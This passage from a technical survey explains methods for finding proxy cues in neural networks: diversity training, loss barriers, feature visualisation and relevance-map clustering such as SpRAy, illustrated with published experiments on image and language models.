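Some solutions are much rarer than that. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small language models that differed only in their seed. The training text described geometric relations among 5,175 cities. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate an angle defined by four cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on mixed sets. The pretraining losses fell within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed sets ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 models (5.4%) reached 30%. With ten runs, an investigator would miss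 all such models 57% of the time, and would need 54 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. Keeping only the models with the lowest pretraining loss wouldn't have helped, since the best tenth by loss contained just two of the 15.

More runs also produce more differences by chance. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), error rates across 1,000 fine-tunings of the smaller version of BERT on a paraphrase task had a standard deviation of 0.80 points. The estimated standard deviation for an unlimited test set was 0.21, so most of the apparent variation came from the particular test examples. For the larger BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation was real. Rerunning the stress test on fresh inputs is a simple check, because a model that relies on a different proxy should stand out both times.

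### Forcing the second model to differ

Models trained from different seeds often reach the same solution because training favours simple cues. In a toy task with three input features in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), independently trained models all used a roughly equal mix of the features. Comparing seeds would have revealed no variety there, although every model used all three cues.

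Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced a method called D-BAT that penalises agreement. They train a first model normally. They then train a second one to fit the same labelled data while disagreeing with the first on a separate collection of unlabelled inputs. For a task with two possible answers, let p1 and p2 be the probabilities that the two models give to the first answer. The penalty on each unlabelled input is

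−log(p1(1 − p2) + (1 − p1)p2).

The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models would give different answers if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. When both models assign 0.9 to the same answer, that probability is 0.18 and the penalty is about 1.71. When one assigns it 0.9 and the other 0.1, the probability is 0.82 and the penalty is about 0.20. If the first model assigns 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 whatever the second model assigns, so the method pushes the second model away from the first only where the first model's probability differs from 0.5.

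In the "dominoes" tasks, each training picture joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a picture of clothing or a vehicle, and either half was enough to predict the label. The digit was random in the test pictures. The table also includes Waterbirds and a set of tissue images whose test images come from a different hospital. Pagliardini and colleagues trained two models with D-BAT each time and reported the one that did better on validation data.

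| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled inputs like the test | D-BAT, other unlabelled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not reported |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

On the digit-and-vehicle pictures, ordinary training scored 50.0% with a standard deviation of 0.0 across runs, so more seeds would probably not have revealed that the vehicle could serve as a cue. D-BAT did reveal it, but its gain depended on the unlabelled inputs. Most of the gain disappeared when those inputs paired digits with frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks (last column).

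Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, or "heads". Every head has to fit the labelled data, and the heads' answers on unlabelled inputs have to be close to statistically independent. They argue that requiring the heads to disagree isn't enough, because one head can use the same cue as another and reverse the answer. Requiring independence rules this out, because a reversed answer can be worked out from the original.

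Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had the matching background. On the worst combination of bird and background, the better of two heads reached 82.4% accuracy. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8%, and picking the better of them raised this only to 36.0%, so the gain came from making the solutions differ. By default, they pick the head by labelling 16 of the inputs on which the heads disagree most. An investigator who only wants to know which cues are available can skip this step and examine both heads. For one picture containing a digit and a vehicle, attribution maps showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle.

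*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs no unlabelled inputs. It trains a set of models and penalises pairs whose *input gradients* point in similar directions. An input gradient measures how the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. For the scores 3a and 3b, the gradients are at right angles, so the penalty is at its lowest. For 2a + b and a + 2b, the cosine of the angle between the gradients is 0.8, so the penalty is high even though the two models give opposite answers on conflict inputs. Lee and colleagues' own version of this method, with two models, reached only 33.4% on their modified Waterbirds. Teney and colleagues later reported an extension that needs fewer models than the original.

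### Which inputs to disagree on, and when to stop

The two-cue model shows why the choice of unlabelled inputs matters. If every unlabelled photograph is a conflict input, a background model and a bill model disagree on all of them, which D-BAT rewards. DivDis penalises the same pair heavily, because each model's answer determines the other's. If all four combinations of background and bill are equally common, the two models disagree half the time and their answers are independent, as DivDis requires. D-BAT still pushes the second model to disagree on photographs where both cues give the same answer. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found in experiments that both methods were sensitive to the mix of unlabelled inputs, and that neither was best for every mix.

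If the cues also always go together in the unlabelled photographs, a model that uses the bill and one that uses the background agree on every photograph, so switching cues does not reduce the D-BAT penalty. The second model can still reduce it by learning to recognise the unlabelled collection, perhaps from its image quality, and reversing its answers there. Nothing in ordinary training would favour this reversal. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails when telling the two collections apart is easier than learning a different cue. An investigator can detect this failure by testing the second model on conflict inputs from a third source, where a model that follows the bill should still do so.

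The number of models or heads doesn't measure the number of proxies. When Lee and colleagues gave a network 20 heads on a task with two input features, the heads spread over the whole range of straight boundaries that fitted the training data, including boundaries that mixed both features. It is sensible to stop adding models once each new one either loses accuracy on ordinary data or behaves like an earlier one on fresh conflict inputs. If only one rule fits the training data, DivDis won't produce different heads. But failure to find a second solution is weak evidence that none exists, because the unlabelled inputs may not include cases where the cues disagree.

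### Looking for a barrier between two runs

One way to judge whether two training runs solve the task differently is to mix their weights. If A and B are the two sets of weights, the mixture (1 − λ)A + λB moves in a straight line from one network to the other as λ goes from 0 to 1. *BUMP* (2026) defines the *loss barrier* as the highest loss along that line minus the average loss of the two ends. If the ends have losses of 0.40 and 0.44 and the worst mixture has a loss of 0.95, the barrier is 0.53. Networks with almost no barrier between them are called "linearly connected".

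Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, applied this to McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models. They compared the five models that did best on the sentence pairs with shared words to the five that did worst. Models within each group were well connected, but large barriers separated the groups. Clustering all the models by a related measure, the largest barrier on any stretch of the line, produced one cluster of models that mostly ignored word order and another of models that were sensitive to sentence structure. Some models near the edge of a cluster moved with further training, but those near the centre stayed where they were.

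Juneja and colleagues measured these barriers on ordinary validation data, so an investigator could use barriers to sort runs into groups before anybody has built a conflict test. The investigator would still need conflict inputs to find out what distinguishes the groups.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) studied what a barrier between two models means. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their losses unaffected. In one experiment, they added a small box to photographs in ten categories, and the box's position indicated the category. Networks trained with and without the box relied on different cues, and there was a barrier on the straight line between them. Lubana and colleagues could still join these networks by a curved path with low loss throughout, so only the straight line is informative. They conjecture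 that if a barrier remains after the neurons of two networks have been matched up, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. They proved this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and supported it with experiments on larger ones.

Matching neurons matters because two networks can do the same computation with their neurons in a different order. Averaging their weights then mixes unrelated neurons and can create a barrier between networks that work identically. Copies that share their early training usually avoid this problem. In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025), copies of a network that split off late enough from a common run were linearly connected. A barrier between two fine-tunings of the same BERT is therefore stronger evidence that they work differently than a barrier between two networks trained from scratch.

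The lack of a barrier is not evidence that two models use the same proxy. A model that scores 3a and one that scores 3b share no cue. Averaging their weights gives a model that scores 1.5a + 1.5b, which is still +3 or −3 on every ordinary photograph, so there is no barrier between them. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge exceptions of this kind. Their definition of similarity is also coarse. Under it, 2a + b and a + 2b are similar because changing either cue affects the loss of both models, yet the two give opposite answers whenever the cues conflict.

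### When full retraining costs too much

Pretraining a very large model 50 times to see what else it might have learned is impractical. Fine-tuning one pretrained model many times, as McCoy and colleagues did, is more feasible but may find only a small part of the range of solutions the data allow. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their pretrained models with 14 seeds each, the fine-tuning seed made much less difference than the pretraining seed, except in models whose performance was already close to the line between failing and generalising. McCoy and colleagues' BERT varied widely from fine-tuning alone, however, so the relative effect of the two seeds evidently depends on the model and the task.

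Fine-tuning can also leave an old proxy in place. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on photographs of which 60% had the box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 photographs without it. The networks scored 98.4% on pictures with a correctly placed box but 23.6% when the box's position was random. They scored 83.4% when the photograph was random and the box still indicated the category, so they were still relying on the box. Lubana and colleagues then added two terms to the training. One forced a barrier between the old and new weights, and the other made the network represent pictures with and without the box similarly. Accuracy with a randomly placed box rose to 73.4%. An investigator using ordinary fine-tuning might therefore get many copies of one solution and miss another that a forced barrier would find.

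Matching a model's outputs doesn't reproduce its generalisation. Yang and Park trained two models that generalised poorly to imitate the outputs of one that generalised well. The share of cases where their most likely next token matched the good model's rose from 81% to 83–84%, but their accuracy on the mixed sets of cities stayed at about 7%. Training them to copy the good model's internal activations instead raised that accuracy to 27% and 28%. The same approach raised the accuracy of Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, from 25.6% to 40.3% on unfamiliar two-step questions. These gaps need not come from rival proxies, though, because a model that fails on mixed sets may just lack a usable map of the cities.

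*Neural Thickets* (2026) suggests a way to produce varied models with less computation than retraining. Adding random noise to the weights of a large pretrained language model produces, within a reasonable number of tries, versions that do better on particular tasks. A method based on this finding performs about as well as standard reinforcement learning for the same computation. An investigator could generate many such versions, keep those that match the original on ordinary tests, and run conflict tests on them. However, all the versions would be close to one pretrained model, and a version may improve on a task while still relying on the same proxies.

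Drawing many answers from a single model takes less compute than retraining, but it can miss alternatives that the task allows. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models task descriptions with details missing, which made their answers 2.79 times as inconsistent on average. But on a large fraction of the tasks, the models settled on one interpretation, and in many cases 25 answers revealed no more than five interpretations.

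### From the retrained models back to the original

Retraining shows which proxies the data and the training procedure permit, but the model under examination may have learned one of them, several or none. Suppose its score is 3a, where a is the background cue, so it uses only the background. A second model trained to disagree with it on conflict inputs will learn to follow the bill. The same happens if the original's score is 2a + b, where b is the bill cue, because it still follows the background on every conflict input. Retraining therefore gives the same pair of models whether or not the original had learned about bills. If the original instead relies on a watermark that neither new model uses, the pair is just as easy to produce, and we learn even less about the original from it.

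D-BAT's digit-and-vehicle result shows that a solution the data allow can be far from the one training normally reaches. The vehicle was a good cue, but ordinarily trained models stayed at chance once the digit was random. The D-BAT model is therefore not evidence that an ordinary model has also learned to use the vehicle.

Retraining yields only candidate cues, and the investigator still has to measure how much the original model relies on each of them.

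## Visualising the different inputs that excite one unit

An investigator can look for cues inside the original model by finding what excites its units. A *unit* is any neuron, channel or learned direction with a measurable activation. A channel is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different positions in the image. The last layer of an image classifier has one unit per class, and the most active one determines the answer.

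*Activation maximisation* makes an image that excites a chosen unit. The investigator starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this many times. The network's weights stay fixed. The procedure looks for the image x that maximises

activation(x) − R(x),

where R is a penalty for looking unnatural. Without the penalty, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that excites the unit but resembles no photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe several ways to prevent this. One penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and another requires the image to keep exciting the unit when shifted, rotated or rescaled. A second model trained on real images gives the most realistic pictures, but then it may be unclear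 which details come from the network under study.

### Why one image is not enough

Many units respond to several visibly different kinds of input, or *facets*. A "grocery store" unit, for example, must respond to both rows of fruit and a shopfront. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) argue in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* that ordinary activation maximisation does not specify which facet to show, so different parts of the image can develop towards different facets, producing a jumble of colours, scales and fragments.

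Alternatively, every run may produce the same facet. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, simulated a cell from the visual cortex that responds to stripes at any position, but slightly more strongly at one. Its response stays above 80% of the maximum as the stripes shift, yet four of six runs from random starts produced the same picture.

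To apply this to proxies in the bird-sorting models, let the "water bird" unit's activation be the model's score, where a is the background cue, b is the bill cue, and a missing cue counts as zero.

| Picture | Background only (3a) | Additive (2a + b) | Conditional | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water and a water bird's bill | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Water, no bill | 3 | 2 | 3 if bright, 0 if dark | 3 |
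| Bill, no background | 0 | 1 | 0 if bright, 3 if dark | 3 |

For the additive model, maximising the unit's activation produces a picture with both water and a bill, which reveals both cues but not their weights. For the conditional and redundant models, a run can stop at a picture with only one cue, because adding the other wouldn't raise the activation. A search for dissimilar pictures that all excite the unit could find water alone and a bill alone. This would be most useful for the redundant model, because conflict tests and single ablations both miss its second cue.

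### Three ways to find more facets

Nguyen and colleagues start the optimisation from averages of real images. For each of the roughly 1,300 training images in a class, they record the 4,096 activations in the layer just before the output. They compress each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis and then to two with t-SNE, a method that places images with similar activations near each other on a map. A clustering algorithm divides the map into ten groups. For each group, they average the 15 images nearest the centre into one blurry picture and run activation maximisation from it. Donglai Wei and colleagues had tried something similar in 2015. According to Olah and colleagues, Wei's group clustered the network's activations over the training set and optimised an image for the centre of each cluster. Nguyen and colleagues note that this earlier work showed only two facets per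 output unit.

Olah and colleagues' own method doesn't need real images as starting points. They optimise several images together and add a *diversity term* that rewards differences between them. For each image they compute a Gram matrix G, whose entry for channels i and j is

G_ij = Σ (activation of i × activation of j), summed over all positions in the image.

An entry is large when both channels are strongly active in the same places. The diversity term is

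C = −Σ cos(G_m, G_n), summed over all pairs of different images m and n,

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two matrices written out as lists of numbers. Two images with the same mix of textures have a similarity of 1, which lowers C. Because G adds up all positions, moving an object across the picture has almost no effect on C.

In one case, a single visualisation looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. The diverse set included pictures without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit responded mostly to fur texture. Real images that excited the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon similar to the fur in colour and texture. Olah and colleagues warn that forcing the visualisations to differ can also create unrelated details, and that clustering real images may separate facets more naturally.

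Cadena and colleagues also optimise a batch of images, but they reward the distance between the two most similar ones. They maximise

Σ activation(x_m) + α Σ log P(x_m) + λ min d(x_m, x_n).

P is the probability that a model of natural images assigns to a picture, and d is the distance between two pictures' activations in the preceding layer. The weights α and λ set the importance of naturalness and variety. Rewarding the minimum distance would work better than rewarding the average, because three copies each of two very different pictures could have a high average distance, but their minimum distance would be zero.

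Cadena and colleagues gave the distance term the largest weight that kept the average activation above 90% of the maximum. In one layer of VGG-19, this made the closest pictures between two and 100 times as far apart as they were without the term. The pictures varied much less for units in a network with the same design but random weights, so most of the variety came from training.

The 90% threshold suits a redundant model, in which either cue alone fully activates the unit. It would tend to hide the separate cues of the additive model, because pictures of water without a bill reach only 67% of the maximum activation. A lower threshold would include these pictures, but also others that show little about the unit.

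### Reading the bell-pepper unit

Nguyen and colleagues' ten pictures for the "bell pepper" unit include a single red pepper on white, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant, on a cutting board and against a dark background. Most of this variety is legitimate, since a bell-pepper classifier should recognise peppers of every colour. The cutting board could be a proxy, or it could appear only because the photographs used to make the starting picture contained one.

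To check whether a facet is a proxy, the investigator can test whether it excites the class unit when the target is absent. Suppose the activation is 12 for peppers on a cutting board and 2 for an empty table. If the empty board gives 11, the board is a proxy, but if it gives 3, the board contributes little by itself. The investigator should repeat the test with several boards and tables, since one picture may contain some other cue.

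The "fishing reel" unit gives a stronger hint of a proxy. When Nguyen and colleagues started the optimisation from a photograph of a fish on grass, it added more fish instead of reels. Fish therefore seem to raise the unit's activation, at least in synthetic pictures. Photographs of fish without reels would show whether the same happens on ordinary input. For some pictures optimised for the "grocery store" unit, the network's top answer was "custard apple" or "fig", with "grocery store" second. Photographs of fruit with no shop in view would be the corresponding test.

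A missing facet is weak evidence that the unit doesn't respond to that kind of input. When the optimisation started from stuffed or cut-open peppers, it produced whole ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may never have learned to associate stuffing with bell peppers, or that whole peppers are so common in the training data that the optimisation tends to produce them. The number of facets doesn't show how many kinds of input excite the unit, because the investigator chooses how many clusters to make.

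### One concept or several

Olah and colleagues found one unit that responds to many kinds of ball, which are facets of one concept, and another that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies, which appear unrelated.

It can be hard to tell whether a unit combines several concepts or responds to a visual detail they share. One hidden unit in Nguyen and colleagues' network responded to turtles and scuba divers, which suggested "something underwater", but also to bells, human faces and trucks. Optimising an image to excite the unit produced something like a turtle with goggles, whatever the starting picture. Attribution maps highlighted round, goggle-like patterns in the real images, so a shared visual detail may explain some of the mixture. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't settle whether the unit combined several concepts.

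A hidden unit that responds to both cats and cars doesn't show that the model has two proxies for one target, because later layers can combine it with other units to recognise cats in one picture and cars in another. A proxy arises if the shared unit lets an object from one class raise the score of another class.

### Atlases of a whole layer

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) found proxies of this kind by mapping whole layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They ran a million training images through the network and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They placed similar activations near each other on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and made a picture for each average. They also estimated which classes each cell supported.

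To compare two classes, the researchers arranged the cells by how much more each supported one class than the other. When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", one cell on the scuba side showed something round and metallic that strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network was apparently using its locomotive features to recognise air tanks. Another cell seemed to respond both to the red stitching on baseballs and to sharks' teeth and pink mouths. When the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a picture of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

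Noodles had a more ordinary explanation. They supported "wok" over "frying pan", probably because the training set had more pictures of woks with noodles.

Carter and colleagues then tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images per set. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two in five images, and in about half when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They compared each patch with a patch of random noise to check that the effect didn't come only from covering up evidence for the original class. The researchers had used the atlas to find cues that nobody had listed, and then used conflict inputs to show that these cues could change the output. But they chose which comparisons to show, and not every picture they tried produced a working patch. Averaging within cells can also hide features, and the result depends on the grid size.

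In CLIP, an OpenAI network trained on images paired with text, some units respond to the same subject in very different forms. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) compares them to cells in the human brain, such as one that responds to both pictures of the actress Halle Berry and her printed name. Goh adapted the diversity method into "faceted" visualisation to study such units. A printed name can be present when its subject is not, and the team found that CLIP used written text to classify images and that misleading text could change its answers.

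### VITAL

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) generate an image that produces realistic patterns of activation, rather than one that maximises activation. They take about 50 reference images, either random members of a class or image patches that strongly excite a hidden unit. For each channel, they sort the activations across positions and average the sorted lists over the reference images. They then change the generated image until its sorted activations match these averages.

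Matching a picture's sorted activations to those of reference images discourages the repeated fragments that spoil many visualisations. Suppose a channel's sorted activations at four positions are 9, 1, 0 and 0 in the reference images, because each contains one dog's eye. A picture covered in eyes might have 9 at all four positions, giving a mean squared difference of 56.5. A picture with one eye could have a difference close to zero.

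For hidden units, VITAL weights each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the unit, so grass that appears behind an animal should contribute little. Görgün and colleagues show several facets of a class by clustering its training images and making one picture from the 50 images nearest each cluster's centre. They also separated the different inputs that excite a single channel, such as mattresses and racing cars.

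CLIP correctly classified 66.6% of VITAL's pictures of ResNet-50's class units, compared with 69.1% of real images. The figure was 29.9% for DeepInversion, the next-best method in the main comparison, and 12.9% for MACO, a leading version of activation maximisation. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's pictures also got better ratings and more accurate descriptions. In another study, with 42 people, VITAL's pictures of nine hidden units led to correct choices 95.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for MACO's.

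These results show that people and CLIP can recognise the pictures, but the pictures may still misrepresent what the network uses. If all the reference images of a water bird contain water, a picture made to match their activations will tend to show water, even if the class unit ignores it. The relevance weights should reduce this problem, but VITAL's standard pictures of class units don't use them. When Görgün and colleagues added the weights for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the picture showed mainly the cap. Adding 20 images from other classes to the reference set reduced CLIP's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.3%, while ResNet-50 itself still assigned 99.9% of the pictures to the intended class.

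### How far to trust the pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that a visualisation can be completely unrelated to how a unit behaves on real images. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic picture. The altered unit still responds to feathers in photographs, but it responds to doughnuts during visualisation, which therefore produces a picture of a doughnut. Altering the whole last layer in this way reduced the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same picture without any loss of accuracy.

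Visualisations can mislead an auditor even when the developer has not tried to deceive anyone. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that photographs and visualisations of the same class produced in an unaltered InceptionV1. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for visualisations were about as different from those for photographs of the same class as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. A visualisation can therefore excite a class unit through different intermediate features than photographs do.

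Geirhos and colleagues also proved that an investigator who knows a unit's highest and lowest activations, and the inputs that produce them, generally can't reliably predict its activation for other inputs. This holds even if the investigator knows that the function is a trained neural network. In the two-cue model, for example, the scores 2a + b and a + 2b both reach their maximum of 3 when both cues point to water, and their minimum of −3 when both point to land, but for a duck on a lawn they are −1 and +1. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations for exploration but not for confirmation.

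*Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a real photograph and raises a unit's activation while penalising changes to the activations in an earlier layer. Its pictures passed a version of Geirhos and colleagues' test: their activations matched those of real images of the class more closely than the real images' activations matched each other. The penalty probably accounts for some of that agreement. The method can also add things that the unit never detected in the photograph. For example, raising the activation of the "school bus" unit turns an iguana into something like a school bus. The paper therefore uses an attribution map to hide changes in areas that originally had little influence on the unit.

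Experiments give mixed results on whether visualisations help people predict activations. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two photographs would strongly excite a channel. People were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images for that channel, 92% after seeing real images that excited it, and close to the 50% expected from guessing after seeing neither. With only one example, the first two figures fell to 65% and 73%. The researchers chose photographs with extremely high and low activations to make the task as easy as possible, so people could do worse on ordinary photographs.

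*Feature Accentuation* used a harder task, with images that excited a unit but were unlike its strongest examples. People scored 50.3% without help, 55.9% with real examples and 58.4% with altered photographs. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage for its method, but the 2.5-point gap over real examples is half the standard error of either figure.

In Borowski and colleagues' test, people predicted a unit's activations better from real images than from synthetic ones, but real images aren't necessarily better for separating proxies. If nearly every photograph that excites a "water bird" unit shows a bird on water, people can predict the unit's response to similar photographs without knowing which cue matters. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation can separate the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. This is still a good reason to use synthetic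 images, provided the investigator then tests the suggested cue on realistic inputs.

### Text instead of images

Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so investigators can't change the input gradually as they can with a pixel. Instead, they can run a large collection of text through the model, record a unit's activation on each passage and sample passages from the whole range, from strongest to weakest. The strongest examples alone can mislead. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for French contracts and 5 for any other French text. The top twenty passages might all be contracts, which would suggest that the unit responds to legal text, while passages from the middle of the range would show that it responds to French. Goh and colleagues found that some units in CLIP change their behaviour noticeably between medium and strong activation, so the same precaution applies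 to images.

The investigator can also optimise a prompt by replacing one token at a time and keeping the replacements that raise the unit's activation. As with images, an unrestricted search can produce nonsense, so it needs a penalty for improbable text. It also needs several different starting prompts or a diversity term, because a single search may find only one facet.

Suppose a unit that should detect angry customers responds to an optimised prompt full of capital letters. The investigator can write friendly messages in capitals and angry ones in lower case, and measure the unit's activation on both. If the friendly messages excite it, the unit is using capitals as a proxy for anger. Ablating the unit can then show whether it affects the model's answers.

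## Clustering predictions by the evidence behind them

Attribution maps estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the model's answer. They are better evidence of what the model used on that input than a picture that strongly excites a unit, which doesn't show how much the unit contributed to the answer. If a model judges some bird photographs by the background and others by the bill, its maps should fall into two groups, and an investigator can find these groups without guessing either cue in advance.

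Most work on clustering these maps uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance R among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) R_j,

where z_ij is what neuron i contributed to neuron j, and z_j is the total that neuron j received. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 6 that received 2 from one neuron and 1 from another passes back 4 and 2. The total stays the same in every layer, so the pixels' scores add up to the output score. In the two-cue model 2a + b, a photograph in which both cues point to water gets a score of 2 for the background and 1 for the bill.

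### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to sort large numbers of maps. It works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image of one class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a grid of 20 by 20 cells and added up the relevance in each cell.
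3. Link each map to the k maps most similar to it. They set k to the logarithm of the number of maps, which is about 6 for 500 maps.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the matrix L = D − W. W has a 1 for every linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair, and D lists how many links each map has.
5. Sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and look for a large gap. The number of eigenvalues before the gap is the number of clusters.
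6. Use the matching eigenvectors to assign each map to a cluster, then inspect the images and maps in each cluster.

Suppose six maps are linked in two separate triangles. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the gap after the second one indicates two clusters. If one link joins the triangles, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The gap is still after the second, and the eigenvector for 0.44 separates the triangles because it is positive on one and negative on the other. When the groups overlap heavily, there is no clear gap, and the investigator has to choose the number of clusters some other way.

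### The horse classifier

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a Fisher vector classifier with a deep network pretrained on ImageNet on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that summarises local image patterns and adds up the evidence in a linear final layer. Its average precision on horses was 80.5% and the deep network's was 81.6%, so the scores gave no reason to suspect that the two models worked differently.

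The relevance maps of the Fisher vector classifier formed four clusters. One highlighted a horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other features of riding events, and the remaining two highlighted a copyright tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, and it predicted "horse" when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car. Removing the tag barely affected the deep network.

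The two tag clusters differed only in whether the picture was portrait or landscape. SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so the same cue in two places can produce two clusters, and the number of clusters may therefore differ from the number of proxies.

The researchers also clustered the horse pictures themselves and the deep network's maps. In both cases the largest gap between eigenvalues came after the first, which indicates a single cluster. The tag clusters are therefore unlikely to have arisen just because the pictures looked alike.

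SpRAy also revealed a proxy in the deep network that the researchers had missed when inspecting its maps by hand. The network needs square inputs, so they had filled out each picture by repeating the pixels at its edge. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue strips, and one cluster of aeroplane maps had its relevance on those strips. Filling the space with random noise instead lowered the aeroplane score more than any other filling they tried. Blue strips raised the aeroplane score of pictures without aeroplanes.

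### What two clusters can mean

Delzer and Bender illustrate SpRAy with Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which half of the zeros are red and all other digits are white. The maps for the zeros form two clusters. Delzer and Bender interpret one as classification by colour and the other as classification by shape.

The shape cluster is good evidence that the network can recognise a zero by its shape, because colour doesn't help identify a white zero. The colour cluster doesn't show that the network ignores shape when a zero is red. A network that adds up colour and shape would also produce two clusters, because only half of the zeros have the colour cue.

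The two-cue model shows when this ambiguity arises. The table gives the relevance of the background, then of the bill.

| Model | Both cues point to water | Bill hidden | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only (3a) | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Additive (2a + b) | 2, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Conditional, bright photographs | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Conditional, dark photographs | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
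| Redundant | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |

When both cues are present and agree, only the conditional model's maps form two clusters. The additive model's maps all have the same 2-to-1 split, so they form one cluster, although the model uses both cues on every photograph.

Once some photographs lack a cue, the additive model forms three clusters and the redundant model forms two. Clustering therefore finds conditional use reliably only among inputs that contain both cues. In a mixed collection, the clusters may just reflect which cues each input contains. This could explain much of the horse result, since the Fisher vector classifier's final layer applies the same weights to every picture but only a fifth of the pictures had a tag. For Coloured MNIST, an investigator could make red sevens and test whether the network classifies them as zeros and, if so, how much less confidently than it classifies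 red zeros.

When the cues are in different parts of the image, an investigator can still detect additive use by checking whether the average map in a cluster shows relevance on both. But a digit's colour and shape share the same pixels, so the investigator has to keep the relevance of the colour channels separate or compute relevance in a later layer, where different neurons may respond to the two cues.

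### Ranking a thousand classes

Researchers can inspect eigenvalues by eye for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, but not for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) therefore gave each class a separability score in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. They represented each map by its entries in the leading eigenvectors, divided the maps into clusters, and compared the spread between clusters to the spread within them. The score is high when the clusters are compact and far apart. They averaged it over several clusterings so that it wouldn't depend on one choice of the number of clusters. They left out one cluster at a time to find which contributes most to a high score.

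"Laptop" ranked highest because many of its training pictures show the same computer from the same angle on a white background. Other suspicious clusters contained watermarked garbage trucks and mannequins wearing stoles. The "carton" class had two watermarks, one of them the Chinese watermark whose effect Li and colleagues measured two years later.

To validate the ranking, the researchers looked for plausible artefacts in the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring and 63 random ones. The score was a strong indicator of an artefact among the highest-scoring classes but close to useless among the others, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes had artefacts. The researchers judged by eye what counted as an artefact, so this is only a rough test.

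In a better-controlled test, they trained ten networks on handwritten digits, each on data in which 20% of the examples of one digit had a distinctive colour. They then gave every validation digit that colour, so that a network relying on it would make many mistakes. The maps separated clearly for six of the ten digits, and for five of those six the network's accuracy on the coloured digits fell below 30%.

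The other cases show that a model can rely on a proxy even when its separability score is low, and that a high score doesn't mean it relies on the proxy heavily. The network trained on coloured eights often mistook other coloured digits for eights, yet its score was close to zero. For the digit 1, the clusters were clear but the network made comparatively few such mistakes.

### When one group is very small

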